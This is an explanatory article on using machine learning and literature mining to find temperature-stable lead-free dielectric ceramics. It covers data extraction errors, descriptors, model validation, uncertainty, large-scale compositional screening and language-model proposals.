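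Training on a wider range of materials may improve some predictions and worsen others. The Japanese dataset covers seven large families of perovskite ferroelectrics, three of them based on lead, as well as tungsten bronzes and other structures. When Murata and colleagues trained a model on everything, its predictions of the peak temperature were wrong by 40 degrees on average. A model trained only on compounds with the ABO₃ formula was wrong by 29 degrees, even though it had fewer training examples. The two models were tested on different materials, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that including unrelated crystals can make predictions less accurate. The full dataset gave slightly better scores for the dielectric constant itself. The Seoul group plotted its ceramics against lead-free materials from earlier papers, so its collection was probably narrower by design, and 1,202 records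 within the right families may be more useful than one would expect from their number.

A small dataset is also easier to check. At five minutes a record, one person could compare all 1,202 with their sources in 100 hours. Doing the same for 20,000 samples would take almost 1,700 hours, close to a working year. Murata and colleagues write that adding even one more type of information to such a large project can take significant time. They recorded only one frequency per sample and had to leave out firing conditions. Firing affects grain size, and barium titanate with grains of about 1 µm can have more than twice the room-temperature dielectric constant of a coarse-grained sample. Without firing conditions, the two results look like contradictory measurements of the same material. Automatic extraction makes it easier to add missing information, because a group that decides halfway through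 that it needs firing temperatures can run the software over its 448 papers again.

The two methods could also be combined, with software filtering papers before people read them. Most of the tools Ning and colleagues tested were good at recognizing papers with nothing to extract. ChatExtract with Qwen 2.5, for example, correctly returned no records for 158 of the 163 papers without band gaps. Such a filter could spare readers many of the papers without usable data, which made up 40 to 50% of those Murata and colleagues opened. However, a tool with a recall of 20% would also filter out some papers that do contain data.

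### Faults to look for in the data

A misplaced point on a curve is rarely serious. In the illustration, an error of two pixels changes the dielectric constant by 10, or 0.4%. Misreading the axis is much worse. Halfway up a logarithmic axis from 100 to 10,000, the value is 1,000, but software set to a linear scale gives 5,050. Overlooking a "×10³" in the axis title makes every value a thousand times too small. Errors this large stand out when all the values are plotted.

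An axis that does not start at zero can cause a subtler error. Suppose a ceramic's dielectric constant rises from 2,400 at 25°C to 2,700 at 125°C, an increase of 12.5%. If the axis runs from 1,000 to 4,000 and the software treats the bottom as zero, it records 1,867 and 2,267. Both numbers look plausible, but the increase is now 21%, and a material within the 15% limit of the X7R code appears to fail. For a model that learns from temperature curves, a wrong starting point is worse than a wrong scale, because multiplying a whole curve by ten leaves its percentage changes unchanged. The best protection is to compare the curve with any value the paper gives in its text or tables.

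Some errors are already in the papers. The formula in a paper is normally the nominal composition, calculated from the powders that the researchers weighed out. Sodium and bismuth both evaporate during firing, so the finished ceramic may contain less of them. A bismuth shortfall of around 2% can turn sodium bismuth titanate from a good insulator into a conductor of oxygen ions. The charges in the nominal formula still balance, so checking the formula won't reveal the shortfall. A sign of the problem is that different laboratories report samples with the same formula whose dielectric losses match at room temperature but diverge when hot. Murata and colleagues name firing quality, insulation and instrument calibration as reasons why published values of dielectric loss vary so much, and they suspect that this noise is partly why their models predicted it less well than the dielectric constant.

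Measuring frequency has a more regular effect. The same ceramic has a lower recorded dielectric constant at higher frequencies, and the gap widens near a relaxor's peak and wherever leakage is strong. Murata and colleagues chose the highest frequency below 1 MHz for every sample, because leakage affects high-frequency measurements less, but above 1 MHz the dipoles may no longer keep up with the electric field. When a graph had several unlabelled curves, they assumed the lowest was measured at the highest frequency. They accept that frequency matters near a relaxor's peak, but argue that it has a small effect compared with composition. That is reasonable for a dataset in which dielectric constants run from about 10 to many thousands, but less reassuring for a search among relaxors, where a shift of a few per cent can decide whether a curve stays within 15%.

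A high dielectric constant does not always mean strong polarization, even when it is measured at the right frequency. The dataset includes calcium copper titanate, CaCu₃Ti₄O₁₂, which is known for its very high dielectric constant. Murata and colleagues attribute this to electronic effects rather than polarization. Their sorting rule classes it as a perovskite-type compound because it fits the general formula ABO₃ closely enough, although its structure is different. It forms an isolated island in their map of compositions, so it is easy to find and remove.

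Records from the same paper share a furnace, a batch of powder and an instrument, so they tend to be too high or too low together. In the data they form small groups that all deviate in the same direction from what other laboratories report. The standard formula for clustered samples gives an idea of the cost. With n records, m per paper and a correlation ρ between the deviations within a paper, the number of independent records is roughly

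n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between records from the same paper, 1,202 records at 2.7 per paper carry about as much information as 650 independent ones. At the same correlation, 20,000 samples at four per paper would be equivalent to 8,000. Related records can also inflate a model's test scores. They are still useful, because many papers on additives also measure the parent ceramic without any, and the spread of those measurements shows how much results for the same material differ between laboratories.

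The hardest fault to detect is the absence of failures. Researchers seldom publish a ceramic that cracked in the furnace, separated into several compounds or conducted too well to measure. Some series of compositions stop abruptly at a certain amount of additive, and the reader can't tell whether the next sample failed or was never made. Murata and colleagues report that papers often give the dielectric constant without the loss, and researchers are probably a little more inclined to leave out the loss when it is bad. A model trained on such data has few examples of failure, so it will predict a respectable dielectric constant for a mixture that does not form a single perovskite phase.

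## Training a model to predict dielectric behaviour

A regression algorithm fits numerical outputs to numerical inputs, so researchers have to convert a formula such as Na₀.₄Bi₀.₄Sr₀.₂TiO₃ into numbers, using the same set of quantities for every material. The simplest choice is the fraction of each element, with a zero for any element the ceramic lacks. This works badly for rare additives. If only three training records contain hafnium, the model can learn almost nothing about it, even if hundreds contain zirconium, whose ions have the same charge and nearly the same size.

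Descriptors ease this problem by replacing element names with the elements' properties. In *Interpretable machine learning-assisted discovery of BaTiO3-based ceramics with enhanced dielectric constant*, Liu, Hao and colleagues started with atomic number, mass, volume and other properties, listed separately for the A and B sites. With inputs like these, the hafnium records lie close to the zirconium ones, so what the model learns from one element carries over to the other.

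When several elements share a site, the usual descriptor is an average weighted by their fractions. Averages can hide what matters most in a relaxor, the random mixture of charges. The A-site ions average +2 in both strontium titanate and sodium bismuth titanate, but in the second half of them are +1 and half +3. A second number, the standard deviation, captures the difference:

s = √[Σ fᵢ (qᵢ − q̄)²],

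where fᵢ is the fraction of ion i on the site, qᵢ is its charge and q̄ is the average charge. The result is 0 for strontium titanate, 1 for sodium bismuth titanate and 0.89 for the mixture of the two in the formula above.

Researchers can easily compute too many descriptors. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning with Prediction Uncertainty Quantification for d33*, computed 65 for 1,113 samples of a lead-free piezoelectric, a dataset about as large as the Seoul group's. If 65 descriptors were unrelated to a property, about three would still pass the usual 5% test for a relationship by chance. Murata and colleagues reduced their set by recursive feature elimination, repeatedly training a model and dropping the descriptor that contributed least.

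The descriptors that remain after selection can offer hints about the physics. Liu and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, and found that the most important descriptors for the dielectric constant were related to polarizability, or how easily an electric field distorts an atom's electron cloud, on both the A and B sites. That is physically plausible, but SHAP shows how the model uses its inputs, which may differ from what causes the ceramic's behaviour. If polarizability and ionic radius rise together in the training data, SHAP can attribute the effect of one to the other.

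### The tolerance factor and 2% of tin

The best-known descriptor for perovskites is the tolerance factor, which measures how well the ions fit together. In a cubic cell with edge length a, the oxygen at the centre of a face is a/2 from the B ion and a/√2 from the nearest A ions. If all these neighbours just touch, then rB + rO = a/2 and rA + rO = a/√2, where the r's are ionic radii, so rA + rO is exactly √2 times rB + rO. The tolerance factor compares the real radii with this ideal:

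t = (rA + rO) / [√2 (rB + rO)].

The ionic radii in strontium titanate are 0.144 nanometres for strontium, 0.0605 for titanium and 0.140 for oxygen, which gives a tolerance factor of t = 0.284 / (1.4142 × 0.2005) = 1.002, an almost perfect fit. Barium ions are larger, so barium titanate has a t of 1.06. They hold the oxygen cage slightly too wide for the titanium, which helps explain why the titanium moves off centre. When t is well below 1, the cages tilt to close the gaps around the A ions.

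The radius of an ion depends on how many neighbours it has. Strontium's radius is 0.144 nanometres when it has 12 oxygen neighbours, as it does on an A site, but the 0.118 nanometres that Xiao and colleagues gave is for six. Using the smaller value would lower strontium titanate's t to 0.91, so everyone who adds data to a collection has to follow the same convention. The standard table has no radius for bismuth with 12 neighbours, so researchers have to extrapolate one.

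If tin, with a radius of 0.069 nanometres, replaces 2% of the titanium in strontium titanate, the average B-site radius rises to 0.06067 nanometres and the tolerance factor t falls by about 0.0009. In a dataset where t has a standard deviation of 0.02, that change is at most a twentieth of a standard deviation. A smooth model with t as its only input would predict almost the same dielectric constant with and without the tin.

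Other descriptors change more:

| Descriptor | No tin | 1% tin | 2% tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance factor | 1.0016 | 1.0012 | 1.0007 |
| Average B-site atomic mass | 47.9 | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| Standard deviation of B-site radius (nm) | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 |
| Share of B-site ions with a full outer d shell | 0 | 1% | 2% |

The last two rows start at zero, so even a little tin stands out. The electron shell also provides information that the radius does not. Zirconium ions are slightly larger than tin ions and reduce the tolerance factor more, but replacing 10% of the titanium in barium titanate with zirconium lowers the Curie temperature to roughly 90°C, while the same amount of tin lowers it to roughly 50°C. A model given only ionic sizes would therefore rank the two additives in the wrong order. Titanium moves off centre partly because its empty d orbitals can form bonds with oxygen. Zirconium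 also has empty d orbitals, but tin's are full.

A model needs relevant training examples as well as descriptors. Many models for small datasets consist of decision trees, which sort materials into groups by thresholds (such as whether t is above 1.01) and predict the average of the training records in the same group. If no training record contains tin, no tree can have a threshold for tin content, so the ceramics with 1% and 2% tin may well fall into the same group and get identical predictions. If some records do contain tin, the model can learn a trend across tin contents and use it to make predictions for 1% and 2%. But these records come from many laboratories and some list the wrong tin content, so the model cannot resolve a difference smaller than the scatter in the data.

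Firing conditions and measured structure can also help a model tell similar compositions apart. In *Deep learning based on small sample dataset*, a study of doped strontium titanate, the inputs include the element ratios, sintering temperature, preparation method, and unit cell dimensions. Neural networks trained on these inputs outperformed gradient boosting, a method in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Researchers searching for new materials can choose a sintering temperature in advance, but they cannot measure the unit cell of a ceramic that nobody has made. A model that relies on those measurements is therefore of little use for screening virtual compositions.

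### Predicting a whole temperature curve

Researchers can predict how the dielectric constant changes with temperature by treating temperature as one more input. Each point on a measured curve then becomes a training example, such as "this composition at 75°C", and the model returns one value at a time. The model can instead return values for a fixed set of temperatures together, but then every training curve has to cover the whole set or the gaps need special treatment.

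Researchers can also describe each curve by a few parameters and predict those. Above the peak of a relaxor, the modified Curie–Weiss law needs the peak value εm, the peak temperature Tm, the exponent γ and a constant K. Suppose a ceramic has a peak of 3,600 at 60°C, γ = 1.8, and half its peak value 200 degrees higher. At 125°C the law gives

εr = 3,600 / [1 + (65/200)^1.8] = 3,180.

If the model puts the peak 29 degrees too low, the result is 2,860, or 10% less. Murata and colleagues' model for ABO₃ compounds had an average error of 29 degrees. Such an error could easily change whether a ceramic appears to meet the 15% limit of X7R. The law also describes only the curve above the peak, so a search over the range from -55°C needs another method below the peak.

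The Seoul group's charts show the predictions as dashed curves running across the temperature range, and any of these methods could have produced them.

Dielectric constants in the literature vary widely, which affects how a model's errors should be measured. Most training methods minimize the sum of squared errors. A 10% error is 10 units for a material with a constant of 100 and 500 units for one with a constant of 5,000, so the squared error is 2,500 times as large and training mainly reduces errors on the high values. Predicting the logarithm of the constant gives both errors equal weight.

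### What "physics-informed" can mean

The Seoul group describes its machine learning as physics-informed, a label that covers quite different methods. In *Embedding science in AI for inverse materials design*, Lyu, Xiong and Zhang (2026) list physical constraints, representations based on mechanisms, and architectures that reflect the physics. They argue that physical knowledge may be particularly valuable when a model has to extrapolate or balance competing goals.

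The mildest version of physics-informed machine learning puts the physics into the inputs and the training data. *Cross-material physics-informed machine learning framework for optimizing nanofiller loading in epoxy nanocomposites* takes this approach to model epoxy insulation that contains ceramic particles. The inputs include the particles' permittivity instead of their name, so the model can be extended to other fillers. The training data also include permittivities calculated with a standard mixture formula for concentrations between the measured ones. These calculated values add no evidence beyond the measurements and the formula, and the algorithm does not force its predictions to obey a physical law.

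Physical knowledge can also enter the training objective, as a penalty for implausible predictions:

total error = Σ (predicted − measured)² + λ Σ (violation)².

The violation might be the amount by which a predicted curve departs from the modified Curie–Weiss law, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. The penalty can help where measurements are sparse, but only if the law is right. A penalty that assumed γ = 1 would push the predictions for relaxors towards the sharp peak of an ordinary ferroelectric. Some rules are safe enough to impose absolutely. For example, the loss tangent of a capacitor material cannot be negative, because the material would then give out more energy than it received. If a model predicts the logarithm of the loss tangent, the loss tangent it implies is always positive.

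A more ambitious approach builds a physical equation into a generative model, which proposes new materials instead of scoring those on a list. *Active learning in latent spaces enables rapid inverse design* (2026) uses the time-dependent Ginzburg–Landau equation, which describes how a pattern of polarized domains evolves towards lower energy. The search covers composition and polarization pattern together. After four rounds of making and measuring samples, it found relaxors based on sodium bismuth titanate that stored about 2.3 joules per cubic centimetre at 20 volts per micrometre, with an efficiency of about 80%. The new measurements probably helped too, so it is unclear how much the equation contributed.

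The Seoul model is most likely physics-informed in the mild sense. According to a caption in *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials*, the training data came from both literature mining and physical knowledge, which fits descriptors better than a special architecture. But the university does not define "physics-informed" there, name the algorithm or list the inputs, and the group may also have used a constraint or penalty.

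### The Tohoku model

Tohoku University's *New Physics-Based AI Model Opens Frontiers in Dielectric Materials Exploration* (2026) describes a model that has the physics of the dielectric response built into its structure. Graduate student Atsushi Takigawa developed it with Shin Kiyohara and Yu Kumagai. The model calculates only the ionic part of the dielectric constant.

The model takes a crystal structure and predicts two things separately. One is the Born effective charge of each ion, which measures how much polarization a small shift of that ion produces. It can differ greatly from the ordinary charge, and for titanium in barium titanate it is about +7 instead of +4. The other is the crystal's phonons, the patterns in which its atoms vibrate together. A physical formula then combines them. For a field along one axis of the crystal, the standard form is

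ε(ionic) = (1 / ε₀V) Σ Zₘ² / ωₘ²,

where V is the volume of the unit cell, ωₘ is the frequency of vibration m, and Zₘ is the charge that this vibration displaces, adjusted for the masses of the atoms. A slow vibration means that weak springs hold the ions, so a field moves them further. Halving the frequency of a vibration quadruples its contribution.

The Tohoku model has this steep dependence built in, so it needs to learn only the charges and vibrations, while an ordinary model would have to learn the dependence from examples. The university reports significantly higher accuracy than with conventional methods. However, the formula magnifies some errors. If a predicted frequency is 10% too low, that vibration's contribution comes out 23% too high, and the softest vibrations matter most in materials with high dielectric constants.

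The Tohoku researchers screened more than 8,000 oxides and identified 31 that were not previously known to have high dielectric constants. Their method would be hard to apply to the Seoul group's problem because it leaves out the dipole contribution, usually the largest in a ferroelectric, and requires a definite crystal structure, whereas the ions in a relaxor are mixed at random. Even a regular arrangement with 1% tin would need a repeating unit of at least 100 B sites, or 500 atoms, and random mixing allows countless arrangements. A model based on average descriptors is cruder, but it needs only the formula and can learn from measurements that include every contribution.

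### Testing on papers outside the training data

Researchers test a model by training it on some of the records and comparing its predictions with the measurements in the rest. In cross-validation, they divide the data into several parts and repeat this test, holding out a different part each time. In their 2019 study of barium titanate ceramics, Yuan, Tian and colleagues used ten-part cross-validation to choose the settings for two of their four types of model.

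When data come from published papers, how researchers divide the records between training and test sets matters a great deal. For example, a paper might report ceramics with 0, 1, 2 and 3% tin from a laboratory whose readings are all 10% too high. If the 2% sample goes into the test set and the others stay in the training set, the model can interpolate between them. Its prediction will also be about 10% too high, so it will match the test record almost perfectly, but it would be about 10% off for a similar sample measured accurately in another laboratory. This problem is called data leakage because information about the test records has reached the training set.

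With a random split, it is almost unavoidable that records from the same paper end up in both the training and test sets. If a paper has three records and each has a one-in-five chance of going into the test set, a test record has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of the other two in the training set. The problem is worse when every temperature is a separate example, because the model may be trained on a ceramic's values at 70 and 80°C and then tested on the same ceramic at 75°C.

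The remedy is to split the data by paper, so that all the records from one paper are in the same set. The Seoul group's 448 papers would divide into five sets of about 90. Even this test may be too lenient if the same laboratory published several papers on one family of ceramics. For a search that leads to tin-containing materials, a more demanding test would be to train the model without any records of materials containing tin, then check how well it predicts those records. Researchers must also choose the descriptors using only the training set in each round, because choosing them from all the data would let the test records influence the model.

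Yuan, Tian and colleagues reduced differences between samples by making all their ceramics themselves under the same conditions, with three hours at 1,350°C to form the compound and three hours at 1,450°C to sinter it. Their data are more consistent than data collected from hundreds of papers can be, but the model's predictions apply most directly to ceramics fired in the same way.

A model can also make large errors despite a high R², a commonly reported measure of the share of the variation in the data that the model accounts for. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the dielectric constants in a dataset have a standard deviation of 0.6, which is plausible for a varied collection. With an R² of 0.95, the typical error in the logarithm is 0.6 × √0.05 = 0.13, which means a prediction about 36% too high or 27% too low. If the percentage error is the same at every temperature, the predicted change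 relative to 25°C is still correct, so researchers who want stable materials should test that change separately. The Seoul group's announcement gives no average error for the dielectric constant or for its change with temperature, and compares predictions with measurements only for the two ceramics the group made with tin.

### What the spread of an ensemble measures

Unlike a single model, an ensemble gives a spread of predictions as well as an average, and the spread indicates how far to trust the average. Yuan, Tian and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of each of three types of model, each on a different resampling of the data. To resample 1,202 records, for example, a computer draws one at random 1,202 times, putting it back each time. Some records appear more than once and others not at all, so a typical resample contains about 760 different ones. The models agree where the data are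 dense, because leaving out some records makes little difference, but tend to disagree where a prediction depends on only two or three records.

Here is how that might look for the change in dielectric constant between 25 and 125°C, with five models instead of 1,000:

| Composition | Predictions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to many training records | −9, −10, −11, −12, −13% | −11% | 1.6 points |
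| In a little-studied region | −2, −9, −11, −15, −18% | −11% | 6.1 points |

Both compositions have the same average prediction, which is within a 15% limit. If the errors follow a bell curve with these standard deviations, the chance of being within the limit at 125°C is 99% for the well-studied composition and 74% for the other. A cautious search would favour the well-studied one. Liu and colleagues used efficient global optimization, which also counts uncertainty in a material's favour, because an uncertain material may turn out much better than its average prediction and measuring it improves the model.

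Those percentages are too optimistic because the spread leaves out the ordinary variation between samples or laboratories. If that variation adds an independent error of 5 points, the standard deviations become 5.2 and 7.9, and the chances fall to 78% and 69%. Researchers can check such estimates against test records. If about 68% of the measurements lie within one standard deviation of the predictions, the estimates are about right, at least for materials like those in the test.

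Far from the training data, the models can give similar predictions that are all wrong. Decision trees show this most clearly. Suppose the dielectric constant of a ceramic falls steadily from 3,000 without tin to 2,000 at 10% tin, the highest tin content in the data. For 20% tin, every tree predicts the average of the records in its last group, which is a little over 2,000. The ensemble might give 2,050 with a standard deviation of 50. If the trend continued, the true value would be 1,000, and the error would be about 20 times the stated uncertainty.

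Other algorithms extrapolate differently, so comparing several types of model can expose some of these cases. But models that use the same descriptors and training data share the limitations of both, including the shortage of failed ceramics in the literature. Researchers can also measure how far a candidate's descriptors lie from those of the nearest training records, and distrust confident predictions for distant candidates. This check can still miss unfamiliar materials, because the tolerance factor and other averages can be nearly the same for a mixture of five unfamiliar elements as for strontium titanate.

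## Narrowing 150 million compositions to 37

A trained model can predict a composition's dielectric constant in a tiny fraction of a second, so researchers can start with a list of every composition they are willing to consider. The Seoul group's list had about 150 million virtual compositions, each a set of element fractions. The group's 1,202 records could cover at most one in 125,000 of them. As Blizovsky points out, no laboratory could make them all. At two ceramics a day, the work would take about 200,000 years.

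### How a few elements give millions of recipes

The length of such a list depends on which elements may occupy each site, how finely their fractions vary, and whether the charges must balance. The university's announcement, *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials*, gives the total but none of these choices.

Suppose that four elements can share the A site and three can share the B site, in steps of 2%. Filling the A site then means dividing 50 steps among four elements. Picture the 50 steps in a row with three dividers between the elements' shares. The dividers can occupy any three of the 53 places, so the number of mixtures is

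53 × 52 × 51 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 23,426.

The same method gives 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 mixtures for the B site. Any A-site mixture can go with any B-site mixture, so there are about 31 million recipes. With 1% steps, the total is 176,851 × 5,151, or about 911 million. Halving the step increases the total this much because five fractions can vary independently, and each has about twice as many possible values.

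Requiring the charges to balance removes most of these recipes. For example, the A-site elements could be sodium, bismuth, strontium and barium, and the B-site elements titanium, zirconium and tin. The B-site ions all have a charge of +4, so the A-site charges must average +2, which happens only when the amounts of sodium (+1) and bismuth (+3) are equal. In 1% steps, just 2,601 of the 176,851 A-site mixtures qualify, and the total number of recipes falls from 911 million to about 13 million. Allowing calcium as a fifth A-site element raises the total to about 460 million. A list of 150 million therefore does not require an unusual range of elements, but many different sets of choices would produce a similar number.

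The two ceramics that the group made offer a clue to the step size. A grid with 2% steps contains no recipe with 1% tin, so if both compositions came straight from the list, the step for tin was 1% or smaller, though the main elements could have had coarser steps. Recipes one step apart have almost the same descriptors and predictions. The list therefore contains far fewer than 150 million distinct materials, and when one recipe passes a model's screen, several around it usually pass too.

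### From the full list to the shortlist

Only one composition in 4 million reached the shortlist. The announcement does not describe the filters, give the number of compositions that passed each one, or explain how the group chose two of the 37. Such steep reductions are not unusual. Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery* reports an earlier search that cut 32 million candidates to 23 in 80 hours. No single filter has to be extreme, since three independent filters that each pass one composition in 160 would reduce 150 million to 37.

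A search for X7R materials could start with rules that are quick to compute, such as charge balance and a range of tolerance factors. The model would then predict the dielectric constant at several temperatures, and the program would discard compositions whose value was too low or changed by more than 15%. Further filters could remove those with a high predicted loss or predictions that varied widely across the ensemble. At 100,000 predictions a second, scoring 150 million compositions at 19 temperatures (every 10 degrees from -55 to 125°C) would take about eight hours, so it is practical to score them all.

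When every filter is a fixed limit, the order of the filters affects only the computing time. When a filter keeps the best few on a ranking, the order can also change which materials remain. If a program first takes the 1,000 materials with the highest dielectric constants and then the steadiest of those across temperature, it will probably return materials whose constants have tall peaks. If it takes the 1,000 steadiest first, it may be left with materials whose constants are only a few hundred.

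The group chose two ceramics that differ by one percentage point of tin. Whatever the reason, the choice is practical because both need the same powders and much the same firing, and a tin-free sample can show what the tin does. But testing two such similar ceramics covers only a small part of the shortlist.

### Rare targets and false positives

Suppose that 1,500 of the 150 million compositions meet the target, and that the model finds all of them but wrongly passes 1 in 100,000 of the other 149,998,500. Even at that low error rate, about 1,500 unsuitable compositions would pass, so half of the resulting list would be wrong. If the model also missed a fifth of the suitable compositions, the wrong share would rise to 56%.

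The result is very sensitive to the rate of wrong passes:

| Unsuitable compositions passed | Number passed wrongly | Wrong share of the list, if the model misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 150 | 9% |

A dataset of 1,202 records is too small to show which row applies. Even if all 1,202 were unsuitable materials and the model rejected every one in testing, researchers could conclude only that it very likely passes fewer than 1 in 400 unsuitable materials. At 1 in 400, about 375,000 unsuitable compositions would pass.

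Starting from a more promising list lowers the share of wrong passes. If 15,000 compositions qualified instead of 1,500, that share would drop from 50% to 9% in the middle row. This is one reason to confine a search to families of materials that already look promising on physical grounds. Neighbouring compositions also get similar predictions, so 1,500 wrong passes might come from only a few dozen misjudged regions. Making one sample from each region would then reveal more than making several from the same one.

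Hridoy, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Expanding the extreme-k dielectric materials space through physics-validated generative reasoning*, give some real success rates. They compared searches for crystals with both a high dielectric constant and a wide band gap, using a figure of merit that works out as the two multiplied together. In every case, researchers checked the proposed materials with quantum-mechanical calculations:

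| Search method | Figure of merit required | Candidates that passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of neural networks | 200 | 1 of 17 | 6% |
| Neural network that reads crystal structures | 300 | 3 of 60 | 5% |
| The Tohoku group's physics-based model | 350 | 38 of 240 | 16% |
| Language model | 350 | 5 of 60 | 8% |
| Swapping similar elements by rule | 70 | 2 of 60 | 3% |

Between 84 and 97% of the candidates in these searches failed. The methods are hard to rank because the searches used different thresholds, and the language-model figure leaves out an earlier set of 60 proposals, none of which succeeded. The searches also covered much more varied crystals than a search among lead-free perovskites probably would, so the Seoul group's success rate may well be better. Both candidates the group made combined a high dielectric constant with good stability, but two samples are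 too few to estimate the success rate for all 37 reliably.

### Why the highest predictions tend to be too high

A search that keeps the highest predictions also tends to select compositions whose dielectric constant the model overestimates. If all 150 million compositions had a true dielectric constant of 2,000, and the model's errors were independent and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, the highest prediction would be about 2,580. In practice, neighbouring compositions have similar errors, so there are far fewer independent errors, but even 10,000 would produce a top prediction of about 2,385.

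Real materials do differ, so a high prediction is partly deserved. If true values and errors both follow bell curves and are independent of each other, the average true value of the materials with prediction p is

m + (p − m) × sₜ² / (sₜ² + sₑ²),

where m is the average of all the materials, sₜ is the standard deviation of their true values and sₑ is that of the errors. Take an average of 1,500, with standard deviations of 400 for the true values and 300 for the errors. The fraction is then 0.64, and materials with a predicted constant of 3,500 have a true value of only 2,780 on average. Stability is subject to the same effect. Compositions that a search selects because their predicted curves are very flat will usually turn out somewhat less flat.

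The size of the overestimate depends on the algorithm. Models that minimize squared error already predict values closer to the average when the inputs contain little information about the answer. An ensemble that averages decision trees also cannot predict a dielectric constant above the highest in its training data, which limits its overestimates. It could still find a new combination of a high constant and a flat curve, but it could not predict a record for the constant alone.

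Errors in the training data make this problem worse. If extraction software records 2,400 as 4,200, the model will predict higher values for similar compositions, and a search for high values will select them. Researchers can catch such errors by looking up the training records closest to each candidate. For 37 candidates with five records each, at five minutes a record, the check would take about 15 hours, much less time than making a series of ceramics that fall short of their predictions.

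### Learning from each new sample

Active learning corrects these errors as the search proceeds. Researchers train a model, use it to choose a few samples, make and measure them, add the results to the data and train the model again. If a ceramic falls short of its prediction, the retrained model predicts lower values for similar compositions in the next round.

The most promising composition is not always the best one to make next. *Artificial intelligence-guided design of high-entropy materials from bulk to nanoscale*, a 2026 review, lists other grounds for choosing a sample, including uncertainty, disagreement within an ensemble, and how much the result would be expected to change the model. Efficient global optimization, the method that Liu and colleagues used for barium titanate ceramics, balances promise and uncertainty in one score. It calculates how much a new sample can be expected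 to improve on the best one measured so far, counting any worse result as zero:

expected improvement = (μ − B) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − B) / σ.

Here B is the best measured value, μ is the prediction and σ is its standard deviation. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. Suppose the best ceramic so far has a dielectric constant of 3,400. A candidate with a prediction of 3,500 ± 50 has an expected improvement of 100, while one with 3,300 ± 400 has 115. The method picks the second, even though its prediction is below the current best, because its larger uncertainty means it could be much better.

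In *Active learning in latent spaces enables rapid inverse design of ferroelectric ceramics*, Xi, Wang and colleagues (2026) arrived at their sodium bismuth titanate ceramics after four rounds of synthesis. Simulating the polarized domains for every composition would have taken too much computing time, so they trained a generative model that represents composition and domain pattern together as points in a compressed space, and searched that space.

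The four rounds were laboratory work, while the 150 million compositions were assessed by computer predictions, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Xi and colleagues' method also relied on computation. It is hard to know how much work the feedback saved without a comparison in which another group makes the same number of samples from a single ranked list. Physical reasoning can also be productive without machine learning. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team achieves progress in multiphase polarization regulation* (2026) describes a separate study in which the same team used simulations of polarization to develop a related ceramic that stored 6.8 joules per cubic centimetre with 95.1% efficiency. That is about three times the energy stored by the ceramics from the active-learning study, but those were designed for weak fields, and stored energy depends strongly on the field.

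Researchers can combine active learning with exhaustive screening by rescoring the whole list after each round. Rescoring would take hours, while making the next samples takes days or weeks. The Seoul announcement describes a single pass and does not mention retraining the model on the new ceramics. A shorter list may still be worthwhile even when scoring takes little computing time. Yuan and colleagues showed in 2019 work on barium titanate that the size of the search space affects how efficiently a search with experimental feedback finds good materials.

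### Proposals from a language model

An exhaustive search can only find materials made from elements the researchers included. Hridoy and colleagues avoided this limit by asking GPT-5, an older OpenAI language model, to propose compounds missing from the Materials Project, a large database of calculated crystal properties.

They first gave the model general requirements and a reference set of 3,646 known materials. Of its 60 proposals, only four behaved as dielectrics in the calculations, and none had a high dielectric constant. For the next 60, they gave it four chemically related compounds at a time. They also added physical guidance, such as choosing B-site ions with empty d shells and A-site ions with the kind of outer electron pair found in lead and bismuth. The model drafted three formulas in each round and kept the most promising, and a program rejected any that were already in the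 database. This produced the five successes, with calculated dielectric constants ranging from 152 to 637, the highest being that of Ba₂TiHfO₆.

Each of these proposals took under three minutes and cost about 25 cents, or $15 for all 60. At that price, running 150 million compositions through the model would cost about $37 million. Generating proposals makes sense when the possibilities are too varied to list, while a fast regression model suits a search that varies the proportions of known ingredients.

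The five compounds are new to the database, but their ingredients are familiar. PbSrTi₂O₆, for instance, has the same composition as an equal mixture of lead titanate and strontium titanate, which researchers have studied for decades. Two of the five contain lead. The calculations treated all five as perfectly ordered crystals and gave no curve of dielectric constant against temperature, so they cannot show whether any would meet X7R. Hridoy and colleagues simulated the atoms of the two best compounds at temperatures up to 800 K (527°C) and found that the structures stayed intact. Such a short simulation can rule out a quick collapse, but not a slow separation into other compounds. Hridoy and colleagues did not make any of the five.

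Proposals failed most often because the crystal was unstable. In the formula behind the Tohoku model, softer vibrations give higher dielectric constants, so searching for extreme dielectric constants leads towards crystals on the verge of instability. If a crystal is too soft, nothing pulls the ions back and the structure distorts into a different one. Other proposals failed because they conducted electricity or had impossible arrangements of atoms.

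Language models can still help researchers find materials that they go on to make. *AI streamlines search for new ceramics that generate electricity* (Dehnel and Lucas, 2026) describes work at Penn State University in which a language model suggested piezoelectric compositions based on patterns in decades of published research. The researchers assessed the suggestions, tested a selection in the laboratory, and built an energy harvester with the resulting material.

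### Predicting whether a perovskite will form

A material with excellent calculated properties may still be impractical to make. In *Material Discovery Bench*, the company Discovered Materials tested seven language models on finding heat-conducting dielectrics for stacked computer chips. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 4.0 new materials per run that passed the computational checks. Across all seven models, the company lists only one material with a plausible synthesis route.

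Researchers can train a classifier to predict whether a set of ingredients will form a perovskite. *Experimental search for high-temperature ferroelectric perovskites guided by two-step machine learning* (2018) used one model to select mixtures likely to be at least 95% perovskite, then a second to predict their Curie temperatures. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Formability and Cubic Phase*, trained a model on 1,502 ABO₃ compounds from the literature. It predicts whether a composition, including one with added elements, forms a perovskite, and then whether that perovskite is cubic. Ionic radii mattered most for the first prediction, as the tolerance factor would suggest. The model covers the right type of oxide for a search like the Seoul group's, but a cubic structure does not by itself indicate a high dielectric constant.

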